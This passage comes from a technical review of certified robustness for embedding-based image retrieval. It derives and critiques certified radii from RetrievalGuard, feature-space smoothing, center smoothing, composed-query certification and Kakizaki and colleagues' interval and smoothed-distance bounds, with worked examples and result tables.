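The encoder in their experiments scales every embedding to length 1, so $F=1$. A margin of 0.2 then gives $R=2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.525)\approx0.125\sigma$. The margin is a difference between two distances, so it cannot exceed the distance between the two gallery embeddings, which is at most 2. The radius therefore never exceeds $2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75)\approx1.35\sigma$, however well the encoder separates the classes. With $\sigma=1$, the strongest noise Wu and colleagues used, even this maximum covers a change of at most 0.9 brightness steps to every value of a 224 × 224 colour image.

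Voting on the class of the nearest image has no such limit on the radius it can certify. If the nearest image has the right class for 95% of the noisy copies, the radius is $1.64\sigma$, which is more than averaging can certify. But averaging can succeed where voting fails, because noise may scatter the individual embeddings so widely that most of them land nearest to a wrong image while their average is still nearest to a right one.

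The formula uses the margin that remains after averaging, which noise tends to shrink. If the embeddings of two noisy copies of an image have an average cosine similarity of 0.25, the averaged embedding has length 0.5 instead of 1. When this happens to all the images, the distances between their averaged embeddings shrink too, but $F$ is still 1. Rescaling the averages to length 1 would not help, because it would also increase how far they can move.

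### What sampling costs

Nobody can compute $g(x)$ exactly, so Wu and colleagues average $n$ noisy copies and subtract an allowance for the error from the measured margin:

$$\underline d=\hat d-4\sqrt{\frac{8F^2}{3n}\ln\frac{4(k+1)}{\alpha}}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of entries in the embedding and $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of error. With $n=100{,}000$, $k=128$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the allowance is 0.068. Doubling $k$ hardly changes the allowance, because $k$ appears only inside the logarithm.

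| Measured margin | Radius without sampling error | Radius from 100,000 copies | Radius from 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.063σ | 0.020σ | none |
| 0.2 | 0.125σ | 0.083σ | none |
| 0.5 | 0.31σ | 0.27σ | 0.18σ |
| 1.0 | 0.64σ | 0.59σ | 0.50σ |
| 2.0 | 1.35σ | 1.30σ | 1.18σ |

The allowance matters most for small margins. With 10,000 copies it rises to 0.215, so a query with a margin of 0.2 gets no certificate.

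#### Does the allowance cover the whole gallery?

RetrievalGuard averages both the query and gallery embeddings over noise, so every stored embedding has its own sampling error. The proof still divides $\alpha$ by only four, regardless of the gallery's size. This is sound for the wrong-class images because the proof applies the error bound to the one that is nearest under exact averages, and that image is the same whatever samples are drawn.

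The proof has a small gap where it applies the same bound to the right-class image that *appears* nearest in the samples. That choice depends on the samples and favours an image whose error brought it closer to the query. A complete proof has to cover every right-class image. Since Stanford Online Products has about five photographs per product, this raises the allowance only from 0.068 to about 0.070. Even covering all 120,000 photographs would raise it only to 0.095, so the gap does not invalidate the method.

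If the attacker can change only the query, the solution is simpler. The proof holds for any fixed gallery vectors, so the operator can store ordinary embeddings, or noisy averages computed once. Then the query is the only source of sampling error, and the allowance falls to about 0.032. Storing ordinary embeddings also saves a great deal of computing. At the three minutes per image that Wu and colleagues report, averaging a gallery of 120,000 photographs over 100,000 noisy copies each would take one graphics card 250 days. A search with unsmoothed gallery embeddings might be less accurate, though, since noise may shift the query's average away from its clean embedding.

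### Results on product photographs

Wu and colleagues trained two versions of a ResNet-50 on 11,318 products from Stanford Online Products, one on clean images and the other on images with added noise. They tested both on 1,000 other products, with a gallery of roughly 5,000 photographs. The version trained on noisy images had a higher certified Recall@1 at every noise level they tried, from $\sigma=0.1$ to $\sigma=1$.

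With low noise, many queries were certified at small radii but none at larger ones. More noise allowed larger certified radii but lowered recall at small ones. The formula predicts only the cutoff at low noise, since no margin can give a radius above 0.135 when $\sigma=0.1$. Wu and colleagues also found that embeddings with more entries were more robust, and they suggest that the extra entries let the encoder place different products farther apart.

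The rejection rates indicate how wide the margins were. With $\sigma=1$ and 10,000 copies, the method rejected 14% of the samples because their measured margins, between 0 and 0.215, were too small to survive the allowance. With 100,000 copies, the rejection rate fell to about 4%, so few samples had margins below 0.068. Most margins were thus many times wider than the 0.004 gap we might expect between the tenth and eleventh images in a long list. The guarantee concerns the class of the nearest image, and training separates the classes.

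Increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to 100,000 improved certified recall considerably, but a further increase to a million helped little. Changing $\alpha$ made almost no difference. More computing power would therefore not improve these results much, since the remaining limits are the margins and the bound itself.

### Movement along a single line

The bound on $g$ limits movement in every direction, but swapping two gallery images requires movement in one particular direction. We can use this to get a larger radius from the same noisy copies.

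Take two fixed gallery embeddings of length 1, $c_1$ from the right class and $c_2$ from a wrong one, and let $u$ be the direction from $c_2$ to $c_1$, scaled to length 1. The first image is closer to the query exactly when $m=u\cdot g(x)$ is positive. Now $m$ is the average of $u\cdot h(x+\eta)$, a single number between −1 and 1, so $(1+m)/2$ is the average of a number between 0 and 1. By the inequality of Salman and colleagues, $\Phi^{-1}\bigl((1+m)/2\bigr)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of change in the image. The order of the two images is therefore safe up to

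$$R_{\text{line}}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+m}{2}\right).$$

Suppose the averaged query is at distance 0.6 from $c_1$ and 0.8 from $c_2$, and the two gallery embeddings are 0.7 apart. The margin is 0.2, and RetrievalGuard certifies $0.125\sigma$. The distance to the boundary is

$$m=\frac{0.8^2-0.6^2}{2\times0.7}=0.2,$$

which gives $R_{\text{line}}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.6)\approx0.253\sigma$, about twice as much. The gain comes almost entirely from the geometry. The half-margin rule stops at a movement of 0.1, but the embedding has to travel 0.2 to reach the flat boundary between the images.

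Large margins bring a second gain. An average close to its highest possible value can only fall slowly at first. The bound on the whole vector does not depend on the average's starting value, but $\Phi^{-1}$ takes that value into account, so the ceiling of $1.35\sigma$ disappears and the radius grows without limit as $m$ approaches 1.

If the gallery embeddings differ in length, the boundary is at some value $b$ other than zero, and the radius becomes

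$$\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+m}{2}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+b}{2}\right)\right).$$

This radius is never smaller than RetrievalGuard's. For a given distance $m-b$, it is smallest when the average and the boundary are equally far from zero on opposite sides, where it equals $2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\tfrac12+\tfrac{m-b}{4}\bigr)$. This expression equals RetrievalGuard's radius when $m-b=d/2$ and increases with $m-b$, which is always at least $d/2$.

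An operator can certify the class of the nearest image by testing one photograph of the right class against every photograph of a wrong class. Five right images and 5,000 wrong ones make 25,000 pairs, but with 100,000 copies and a 1% chance of error, the sampling allowance on $m$ is still only about 0.017. This allowance reduces the radius in the example from $0.253\sigma$ to $0.23\sigma$, compared with $0.083\sigma$ for RetrievalGuard after its own allowance. The test requires no extra runs of the encoder. Whether real galleries give a similar gain depends on how far apart the competing images are.

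### A limit on the angle

*Feature-Space Smoothing* averages embeddings in the same way but limits the angle by which they turn. Its aim is a guarantee for the encoder alone, which different tasks can then share. For embeddings of length 1, it measures how steady the encoder is under noise by

$$S(x)=\frac12\Bigl(1+\mathbb E\bigl[\cos\bigl(h(x+\eta),h(x)\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

This is once more the average of a number between 0 and 1, so the same inequality gives

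$$\cos\bigl(g(x+\delta),h(x)\bigr)\ge2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\bigl(S(x)\bigr)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)-1,$$

as long as the right side is positive. If the noisy embeddings have an average cosine of 0.9 with the clean one, then $S=0.95$, and a perturbation of $0.5\sigma$ leaves a cosine of at least 0.75.

Ordinary encoders are not very stable under Gaussian noise. The paper therefore leaves the encoder unchanged and adds two small networks, one with about 10 million parameters that removes noise from the image before encoding, and one that corrects the embedding afterward. Certification required the cosine to provably stay above 0.5. With $\sigma=0.5$, CLIP had an average certified radius of 0.101 on its own and 0.455 with the two networks added. SigLIP 2, a newer public encoder for images and text, went from 0.134 to 0.514, and EVA-CLIP went from 0.009 to 0.363.

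The added networks were trained on 5,000 ImageNet images from 50 classes, and the test images came from the same classes. The certified radii may therefore be smaller on a gallery of images from other classes.

Attacks on the protected encoder suggest that it is much more robust than the proofs show. For CLIP, the certificate covered 37.2% of images at a perturbation $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5 and 0.8% at 0.75. The strongest attack in the paper pushed the cosine below 0.5 for 2% of images at norm 2 and 94.6% at norm 8. A stronger attack might succeed more often, so the true robustness is somewhere between the certified level and the level measured under attack.

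#### Two captions with close scores

A cosine above 0.5 means little for retrieval unless the right answer leads by a wide margin. For a search through fixed captions, the query's embedding may turn by an angle $\theta$ before the first caption loses its place, and the certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}\bigl(S(x)\bigr)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}\right)\right).$$

Suppose that the best caption has a similarity of 0.30 to the photograph and the next one 0.28, and that the two captions have a similarity of 0.7 to each other. Then

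$$\sin\theta=\frac{0.30-0.28}{\sqrt{2(1-0.7)}}\approx0.0258,\qquad\cos\theta\approx0.9997.$$

The radius is positive only if the average cosine under noise exceeds 0.9997. This threshold applies even without an attack, because the method compares the averaged embedding of the attacked image with the unaveraged embedding of the clean one. The permitted angle of 1.5 degrees therefore has to cover the effect of the averaging as well as the attack.

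The paper's encoders are far from this. For CLIP with $\sigma=0.25$ and the added networks, the average radius of 0.267 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.92. The paper reports that 0.0% of ImageNet pictures were certified at a radius of 0.5, so practically none had an average cosine above 0.993. If a rival caption were as similar as in the example, the best caption would need a lead of more than 0.09 to get any certificate.

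Sampling is also a problem because the paper uses only 10,000 noisy copies. Even if every copy's embedding matched the clean one perfectly, no method that works for every encoder could prove an average cosine above 0.9986 with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. Proving 0.9997 would take more than 41,000 copies.

The test along a line avoids this difficulty because it needs the first caption to lead on average under noise, however far the embedding drifts in other directions. If the lead of 0.02 survives the noise, then $m\approx0.026$ and the radius is $0.032\sigma$. For $\sigma=0.25$ that is 0.008, which is small but positive.

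#### The results on COCO

The paper tests retrieval on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, by using each of 5,000 test photographs as a query to search the captions. The table gives the share of photographs for which the top-ranked caption was correct, and the share that the paper reports as certified at various radii.

| Encoder and noise | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0 | Radius 0.125 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
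|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, σ = 0.125 | 56.1% | 51.9% | 19.6% | 16.8% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, σ = 0.25 | 56.1% | 45.2% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 9.3% |
| CLIP, σ = 0.5 | 56.1% | 26.8% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| SigLIP 2, σ = 0.125 | 67.7% | 65.4% | 32.4% | 29.2% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP 2, σ = 0.25 | 67.7% | 60.1% | 27.3% | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| SigLIP 2, σ = 0.5 | 67.7% | 43.9% | 13.0% | 10.5% | 7.1% |

On ImageNet, with the same CLIP encoder and $\sigma=0.5$, the method certified 72.6% of images at radius 0.5, about as many as ordinary randomized smoothing with votes (73.3%). On COCO it certified 3.6%. The paper attributes the difference to the margins: ImageNet classes have learned prototypes that are far apart, whereas many COCO captions describe nearly the same scene. COCO also has several correct captions for each photograph, so the runner-up may also be correct, and, as with other near-duplicates, the exact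 first caption is hard to certify.

That explanation is plausible, but the COCO figures are surprisingly high. For CLIP's 9.3% at radius 0.5 with $\sigma=0.25$, the formula requires $\Phi^{-1}(S)$ to exceed the threshold for the captions by 2. If the COCO photographs were no steadier under noise than the ImageNet ones, $\cos\theta$ would have to be below 0.5, and the best caption would have to lead a rival with similarity 0.7 by at least 0.67. Perhaps the COCO photographs are steadier, but even the greatest steadiness that can be proved with 10,000 copies would require a lead of about 0.5, which is impossible if the best caption scores 0.30 and the rival's score is not strongly negative.

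Keeping a correct caption in the top five is generally easier than keeping the first caption, as the paper says. Yet in the same row of results, for CLIP with $\sigma=0.25$ and radius 0.125, it reports 17.3% for the top five and 19.6% for first place. The paper says that it computed radii for the classification baseline from a lower confidence limit, but it mentions only the estimated score for its own method. Using the estimate without a confidence limit would inflate the results, though it would hardly explain leads of this size. Until someone reproduces the COCO results, they are weak evidence that the method can certify retrieval.

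The averaging is also useful without a certificate, and it then takes much less computation because it can use eight noisy copies per image instead of 10,000. With eight copies, LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, took 0.89 seconds per image, compared with 0.53 without averaging. Its accuracy in a ten-class test under the strongest attack rose from 3.8% to 87.2%. As with adversarial training, the evidence is that certain attacks failed.

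### The centre of the cloud

*Center smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) works for outputs whose distances can be measured, even if they can't be averaged. It returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. For an encoder, if a ball of radius $\rho$ around this centre contains a share $q$ of the noisy embeddings, it still contains more than half of them after the image is perturbed by less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$. The smallest ball for the perturbed image also contains at least half and has a radius of at most $\rho$, so the two balls overlap and the centre has moved by at most $2\rho$.

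Suppose the margin is 0.2, so the embedding may move by just under 0.1. If 99% of the noisy embeddings lie within slightly less than 0.05 of the centre, the certified radius is $2.33\sigma$, compared with $0.125\sigma$ for RetrievalGuard. The bound for averaging does not improve when the encoder is very steady under noise, because it assumes the worst case for every embedding.

But few encoders are that steady. If the noisy embeddings have an average cosine of 0.92 with the clean embedding, their typical distance from it is 0.4. If they are scattered that widely around their centre too, hardly any lie within 0.05 of it, and center smoothing certifies nothing. The average embedding still moves slowly in that case, and RetrievalGuard's radius is small but positive.

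### Searching with an image and a text

A composed image query combines an image with text, such as a photograph of a dress with the words "the same in red". *Optimizing Certified Radius of Zero-shot Composed Image Retrieval via Text Guidance* adapts the averaging approach to these queries, for encoders not specially trained on them, and extends the guarantee from the nearest image to Recall@K.

The system adds the averaged embedding $v$ of the photograph to the embedding $w$ of the text and ranks the gallery by cosine similarity with the sum. Let $t$ be the embedding of the target image and $c$ that of the rival it has to stay ahead of to keep its place in the top K. Since both have length 1, the target's lead is proportional to

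$$\underbrace{\lVert v-c\rVert^2-\lVert v-t\rVert^2}_{\text{image}}+\underbrace{\lVert w-c\rVert^2-\lVert w-t\rVert^2}_{\text{text}}.$$

The attacker perturbs only the photograph, so the second part is constant. If it is positive, it gives the target a lead that the attacker cannot touch. Writing $d_w$ for the text part, the paper proves that $t$ stays ahead of $c$ while the image embedding moves by less than

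$$\frac{\lVert v-c\rVert-\lVert v-t\rVert}{2}+\frac{d_w}{8}.$$

The first term is the half-margin rule again. The paper reverses one inequality in deriving the 8, but the resulting condition is much stricter than necessary, so the guarantee against that rival still holds. The distance to the exact boundary between the two images is the whole lead divided by $2\lVert t-c\rVert$. If the text part is 0.1 and the two images are 0.7 apart, the text adds 0.071 to the permitted movement, but the paper's formula counts only 0.0125.

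The proof compares the target with one rival. To guarantee the target a place in the top K, an operator has to repeat the comparison for every rival ranked K-th or lower. Once the text counts towards the score, a lower-ranked image can overtake the target more easily than the K-th rival can, for instance if the photograph's embedding has to move only a little in that image's direction.

#### More abstentions

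The paper treats the gallery embeddings as fixed, so only the query's average has a sampling error. It also uses a slightly sharper formula for that error. With 128 entries, 100,000 copies and $\alpha=0.01$, it would subtract 0.014 from the permitted movement. RetrievalGuard's allowance of 0.068 on the margin equals 0.034 on the same scale.

The method nevertheless abstained more often than RetrievalGuard. With 10,000 copies, it found the target but could not certify it for 38% of the samples. This share fell to 24% with 25,000 copies, 17% with 50,000 and 13% with 75,000. Since the method's allowance is smaller than RetrievalGuard's, its leads must be narrower. We would expect this because the method needs one particular image to stay in the list and its encoder has had no training for the task, whereas RetrievalGuard accepts any photograph of the right product and uses an encoder trained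 on similar ones.

Sampling is even slower with larger encoders. For a model with two billion parameters, the paper reduced the number of copies to 1,000. Each query then took about a minute on one graphics card, a tenth of the time needed for 10,000 copies. With 1,000 copies, the allowance on the permitted movement is about 0.15, so a target would need a margin of roughly 0.3 to be certified without help from the text. The paper cites this run for its robustness against actual attacks.

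#### Optimised noise

The method also changes the noise to enlarge the radius. Starting from zero, it takes one gradient step for each Gaussian sample to move the noisy photograph's embedding towards the text's embedding. It then uses the final noise to compute the averaged embedding and the certified radius.

It is doubtful that the certificate survives this step. The proof needs the average of $h$ over Gaussian noise centred on the submitted image. If the method adds the optimised noise $s(x)$ to the photograph and then averages over fresh Gaussian noise, it computes $g(x+s(x))$. For the attacked photograph it computes $g(x+\delta+s(x+\delta))$. The inputs to $g$ now differ by

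$$\delta+s(x+\delta)-s(x),$$

and the certificate only limits the first term. The optimised noise comes from the gradients of an ordinary network, which a small perturbation can change completely, and the proofs of the paper's theorem and sampling lemma contain no limit on that change. If the method instead averages over the optimised noises themselves, the samples no longer follow the Gaussian distribution and are not independent, since each one builds on those before it. The error allowance then fails too.

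The paper reports a much tighter limit on movement than RetrievalGuard's under the same settings. For some encoders, the embedding can move as far as RetrievalGuard's limit allows, so no tighter limit that depends only on $\sigma$, $F$ and the size of the perturbation can hold for every encoder. A tighter limit has to use other information, such as the position of the average, which the test along a line uses.

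Moving the optimisation inside the encoder could make it safe, because the bound holds for any function $h$ whose outputs have limited length. This means $h$ may adjust each noisy image before computing its embedding. The method would draw plain Gaussian noise, run the adjustment separately on each noisy copy, and average the resulting embeddings. Each of the 10,000 copies would then need its own gradient steps.

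## Certifying retrieval by bounding distances and ranks

RetrievalGuard bounds how far an embedding can move to guarantee the class of the nearest image. Kakizaki and colleagues bound the distances between embeddings, which gives a guarantee for the rank of any gallery image and also covers an attacker who alters the whole gallery. They published a version based on intervals in 2023 and added one based on noise in 2025.

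### From distances to ranks

Suppose we know a lower limit $\underline d_c$ and an upper limit $\overline d_c$ on the distance between the query and each gallery image $c$, and that these limits hold for every perturbation up to size $\varepsilon$. If the lower limit for $c$ is above the upper limit for another image $c_i$, then $c$ always ranks behind $c_i$. If the upper limit for $c$ is below the lower limit for $c_i$, then $c$ always ranks ahead. In a gallery of $N$ images, counting both groups gives

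$$1+\#\{c:\overline d_c<\underline d_{c_i}\}\ \le\ \mathrm{Rank}(q+\delta,c_i)\ \le\ N-\#\{c:\underline d_c>\overline d_{c_i}\}.$$

If 985 of 1,000 images are certain to stay behind $c_i$, then $c_i$ cannot fall below rank 15. To certify that it stays in the top ten, we need 990 images that are certain to stay behind it.

For a gallery attack, the query stays fixed and the bounds apply to its distance from each perturbed image. The counting step is the same. Voting treated the gallery as one large input, so the limit on each image's perturbation shrank as the gallery grew. Bounding distances avoids this problem because each distance depends on the pixels of only one gallery image. Every image can therefore change by the full $\varepsilon$, however many others change.

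### Distance limits from intervals

The deterministic version uses interval bound propagation, which gives a lower limit $l_j$ and an upper limit $u_j$ for each entry of the query's embedding. Together these intervals form a box that contains every embedding the attacker can produce. The limits on the distance to a gallery embedding $c$ are the distances to the farthest and nearest points of the box:

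$$\overline d_c^{\,2}=\sum_j\max\bigl(|u_j-c_j|,|l_j-c_j|\bigr)^2,\qquad \underline d_c^{\,2}=\sum_j\max\bigl(0,\ l_j-c_j,\ c_j-u_j\bigr)^2.$$

Certification takes little computation. For a gallery of $N$ images, Kakizaki and colleagues put the number of network runs at $N+3$ for a query attack and $3N+1$ for a gallery attack. The operator has usually computed the $N$ gallery embeddings already, so a new query needs about three runs.

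But the comparison can fail even when the ranking is safe. Suppose the query's embedding lies in the box $[0.1,0.3]\times[-0.5,0.5]$ and two gallery images are at $(0,0)$ and $(0.8,0)$.

| Gallery image | Smallest distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The two distance ranges overlap, so the test cannot rule out that the second image overtakes the first. But the first image is nearer at every point in the box, because the box ends at 0.3 on the first axis and the line halfway between the images is at 0.4. The first distance reaches 0.58 only at the corners $(0.3,\pm0.5)$, and the second falls to 0.50 only at $(0.3,0)$, so no single query gives both distances. The linear test, which treats the gallery as the last layer of a classifier, compares the two images directly and certifies this case.

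The linear test has no such advantage for gallery attacks. Each gallery image has its own box, so the attacker can push one image to the far side of its box and pull another to the near side at the same time. Comparing the two distance ranges therefore adds no slack beyond what the boxes already have. The distance test suits gallery attacks but is stricter than necessary for query attacks.

### Training for narrow ranges

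With an encoder trained in the ordinary way, the ranges were so wide that the test failed for every query and gallery image in the experiments. Kakizaki and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the triplet loss $L$. For a training image $a$ and another image $x$, let $w(a,x)$ be the larger of the two gaps between the actual distance and its limits. *Tightly bounding training* minimises

$$\kappa\,L(a,p,n)+(1-\kappa)\bigl(w(a,p)+w(a,n)\bigr),$$

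where $p$ has the same class as $a$ and $n$ a different one. As in certified training for classifiers, $\varepsilon$ starts at zero and rises gradually. The weight $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 0.5 in the meantime, so the encoder first learns to retrieve and then to keep the ranges narrow.

A second method fine-tunes the finished encoder, without labels, on the gallery it will search. It penalises a wide range for every pair of gallery images, and it also penalises moving an image's embedding from its original position, to preserve retrieval quality. This partly addresses the problem that an encoder's designer doesn't know the gallery in advance, but the operator may have to repeat the fine-tuning as the gallery changes.

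### Does certified training for classifiers help?

To test whether robustness transfers from classification to retrieval, Kakizaki and colleagues trained a classifier with the interval method of Gowal and colleagues, removed its last layer and used the rest as an encoder. They compared it with an encoder trained with the triplet loss alone, one trained adversarially for retrieval, and one trained with their own method. All four were six-layer convolutional networks with 128-dimensional embeddings. The tests used 1,000 queries and 1,000 gallery images from each of three datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing).

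The attack altered the query to raise one randomly chosen image of a wrong class in the ranking. It cut the ordinary encoder's Recall@1 from 0.99 to 0.00 on MNIST, from 0.89 to 0.00 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.58 to 0.19 on CIFAR-10. Under the same attack, Recall@1 on these datasets was 0.99, 0.80 and 0.47 with adversarial training, and 0.97, 0.72 and 0.40 with certified classifier training.

The certified scores are quite different. Each cell gives certified Recall@1, Recall@10 and Recall@40 against query attacks, and each column heading gives the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

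| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet loss | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Certified classifier | 0.00 / 0.04 / 0.29 | 0.01 / 0.16 / 0.42 | 0.00 / 0.04 / 0.23 |
| Tightly bounding | 0.15 / 0.66 / 0.89 | 0.11 / 0.44 / 0.71 | 0.02 / 0.18 / 0.48 |

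Kakizaki and colleagues describe the certified scores of both existing methods as zero or nearly zero even for larger K, which is accurate for adversarial training but too strong for the classifier. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier's certified Recall@40 reached 0.42 against query attacks and 0.49 against gallery attacks. At larger perturbations, its Recall@40 against query attacks did fall close to zero, to 0.01 on MNIST and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST at 0.2, and to 0.06 on CIFAR-10 at 3/255. Tightly bounding training scored 0.65, 0.45 and 0.33 in the same settings.

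So training for certified classification gives much weaker certificates for ranks than training to certify ranks. Kakizaki and colleagues conjecture that this is because classification training narrows the range of the class scores but not of the distances. This is plausible because the last layer of a classifier may give little weight to some entries of the embedding. The intervals for those entries can then stay wide with little effect on the scores, but they still widen the range of the distances, which count every entry equally.

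But there are at least two other possible causes. One is the distance test, which fails to certify some safe rankings when the query is perturbed. The linear test might certify more with the same network and intervals. Another is the guarantee itself. Certified Recall@1 requires one particular image to stay first among about a hundred of its class, and classifier training does not encourage clearly different distances for images of the same class. For MNIST, Gowal and colleagues could certify the correct digit for more than 90% of test images at a limit of 0.3, three times the smaller limit here. A search engine that only had to return the right digit might do very well with such a network. The experiment shows that classifier training fails under this particular test and guarantee, but not how much each of the three causes contributes.

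With tightly bounding training, certified Recall@10 on MNIST was 0.92 against gallery attacks and 0.66 against query attacks, even though the gallery attacker may alter a thousand images. One reason may be that an unusually wide box loosens the bounds in every comparison if it belongs to the query, but only in that image's own comparisons if it belongs to a gallery image. Certified Recall@10 requires only one correct image to be certified in the top ten, so one with a narrow box can be enough.

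Fine-tuning to the gallery helped most on CIFAR-10, where it raised certified Recall@40 against gallery attacks from 0.58 to 0.70 at 2/255 and from 0.38 to 0.48 at 3/255. Elsewhere it changed the certified scores by at most 0.06 and sometimes lowered them.

#### A search engine that ignores the query

Training for tight bounds narrows the ranges but reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered ordinary Recall@1 from 0.58 to 0.18. Kakizaki and colleagues note that the drop shrinks as K grows and conclude that it is not a practical problem when K is large.

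This conclusion is doubtful for data with only ten classes. A random list of ten images contains at least one of the right class with probability $1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$, and a random list of forty does with probability 0.985. The new encoder's Recall@40 on CIFAR-10 was 0.97, so a random list would have done as well. Its Recall@10 was 0.81, which is better than chance, but not by much.

Certified recall has the same weakness, because a search engine that ignored the query and always returned the same ten images, one from each class, would be perfectly robust and have a certified Recall@10 of 1.00. This does not affect the comparison between the training methods, but high scores for large K are weak evidence that the search is useful. Certified Recall@1 is much harder to inflate this way, and its best values were 0.16 on MNIST, 0.11 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10.

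#### The collapse on larger photographs

Kakizaki and colleagues also tried tightly bounding training with VGG, an older and deeper convolutional network, on 224 × 224 pixel images from CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Training collapsed, and the encoder returned the same vector for every test image. They attribute the collapse to the intervals, which become extremely wide in deep networks and make the penalty enormous.

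The loss function can favor a useless encoder that maps every image to one point. Such an encoder has ranges of width zero, so its penalty is zero and only the constant $\beta$ of the triplet loss remains. With $\beta=1$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the settings for the small images, its loss is 0.5 per triplet. An encoder that separates the classes perfectly has a loss of half the sum of the two widths, which is higher than 0.5 once the widths add up to more than 1.

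This limitation comes from interval bound propagation and is not specific to retrieval, since classifiers trained the same way also did badly on ImageNet.

### Limits from smoothed distances

For larger images, Kakizaki and colleagues use noise. They scale all embeddings to length 1, so that half the distance between two of them is a number between 0 and 1, and rank the gallery by its average over noisy copies of the query:

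$$s_c(q)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\tfrac12\lVert f(q+\eta)-f(c)\rVert_2\Bigr],\qquad\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

By the inequality of Salman and colleagues, a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $\varepsilon$ moves $\Phi^{-1}(s_c)$ by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$ in either direction. Converting back with $\Phi$ gives the lower and upper limits for the count. An image $a$ is certain to stay ahead of $b$ as long as the upper limit for $a$ is below the lower limit for $b$, that is, for perturbations smaller than

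$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(s_b)-\Phi^{-1}(s_a)\Bigr).$$

This is Cohen's formula for classifiers, except that half-distances replace vote shares and the two terms are in the opposite order.

#### One list worked through

Suppose that five gallery images have average half-distances of 0.20, 0.26, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.50, that $\sigma=1$, and that we know these averages exactly. The table shows what can happen under a perturbation of size 0.11.

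| Image | Half-distance | Limits at size 0.11 | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.171 to 0.232 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.226 to 0.297 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.301 to 0.381 | 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.320 to 0.402 | 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.456 to 0.544 | 5 |

Images 1 and 2 might swap places, and so might images 3 and 4, but no image can move from one pair to the other. The top-2 set is therefore certified at this size, although first place is not.

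The formula gives the exact radius for each guarantee. First place depends on the values 0.20 and 0.26, for which $\Phi^{-1}$ is −0.842 and −0.643. Its radius is half the difference, 0.099. The top-2 set depends on 0.26 and 0.34 and has a radius of 0.115. The full order has a radius of only 0.027 because images 3 and 4 are so close. If we only want image 1 to stay in the top two, the radius is 0.215, since image 3 would have to overtake it.

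If the same numbers came from noisy copies of the gallery images, the radii would hold against an attacker who alters all five images at once. A seller who can alter only image 2 has a harder task, because that image's half-distance has to fall all the way to 0.20, and the radius for first place doubles to 0.198.

#### What sampling does to the list

The averages are estimates, so the method adds the allowance for sampling error, $t$, to one and subtracts it from the other before applying the formula. With 100,000 copies and a gallery of 1,000 images, $t$ is 0.0078. If the five images are the top five in this gallery, the radius for first place falls from 0.099 to 0.073, and the radius for keeping images 3 and 4 in order falls from 0.027 to 0.006.

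The allowance also makes the ranking uncertain when there is no attack. If the estimated half-distances of two images differ by less than $2t$, or 0.0156, their true order may be the reverse. Kakizaki and colleagues therefore also report a lower bound on recall without an attack, counting an image of the correct class only if it is certain to be in the top K.

Against query attacks, comparing pairs directly would give larger radii, as it does with intervals. By the triangle inequality, the distances from any point to two gallery embeddings $a$ and $b$ differ by at most $\lVert a-b\rVert$. The number

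$$\frac12+\frac{\lVert f(q+\eta)-b\rVert-\lVert f(q+\eta)-a\rVert}{2\lVert a-b\rVert}$$

thus always lies between 0 and 1, and its average is above one half exactly when $a$ ranks ahead of $b$. The same inequality then guarantees the order up to

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac12+\frac{s_b-s_a}{\lVert a-b\rVert}\right).$$

If images 3 and 4 are near-duplicates whose embeddings are 0.3 apart, this radius is 0.168 instead of 0.027. The pairwise test is also less affected by sampling error, so it needs fewer noisy copies to tell which of two images is nearer. When their half-distances differ by 0.002, it needs about 23,000 copies if their embeddings are 0.1 apart and 2.3 million if they are 1.0 apart, instead of six million. The pairwise test does not help against gallery attacks, in which the two images change independently.

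### Results on birds, cars and products

Kakizaki and colleagues tested the smoothed distances on CUB, CARS196 (16,185 photographs of cars in 196 classes) and Stanford Online Products. They used a ResNet-50, with 100 queries and 1,000 gallery images per dataset. The table shows the results for an encoder trained on noisy images, with $\sigma=1$ and 100,000 copies. The smoothed recall is the lower limit for noisy queries without an attack.

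| Data and K | Ordinary recall | Smoothed recall | Query attack, 0.01 | Query attack, 0.05 | Gallery attack, 0.01 | Gallery attack, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 1 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CUB, 50 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| CUB, 300 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| CARS, 1 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
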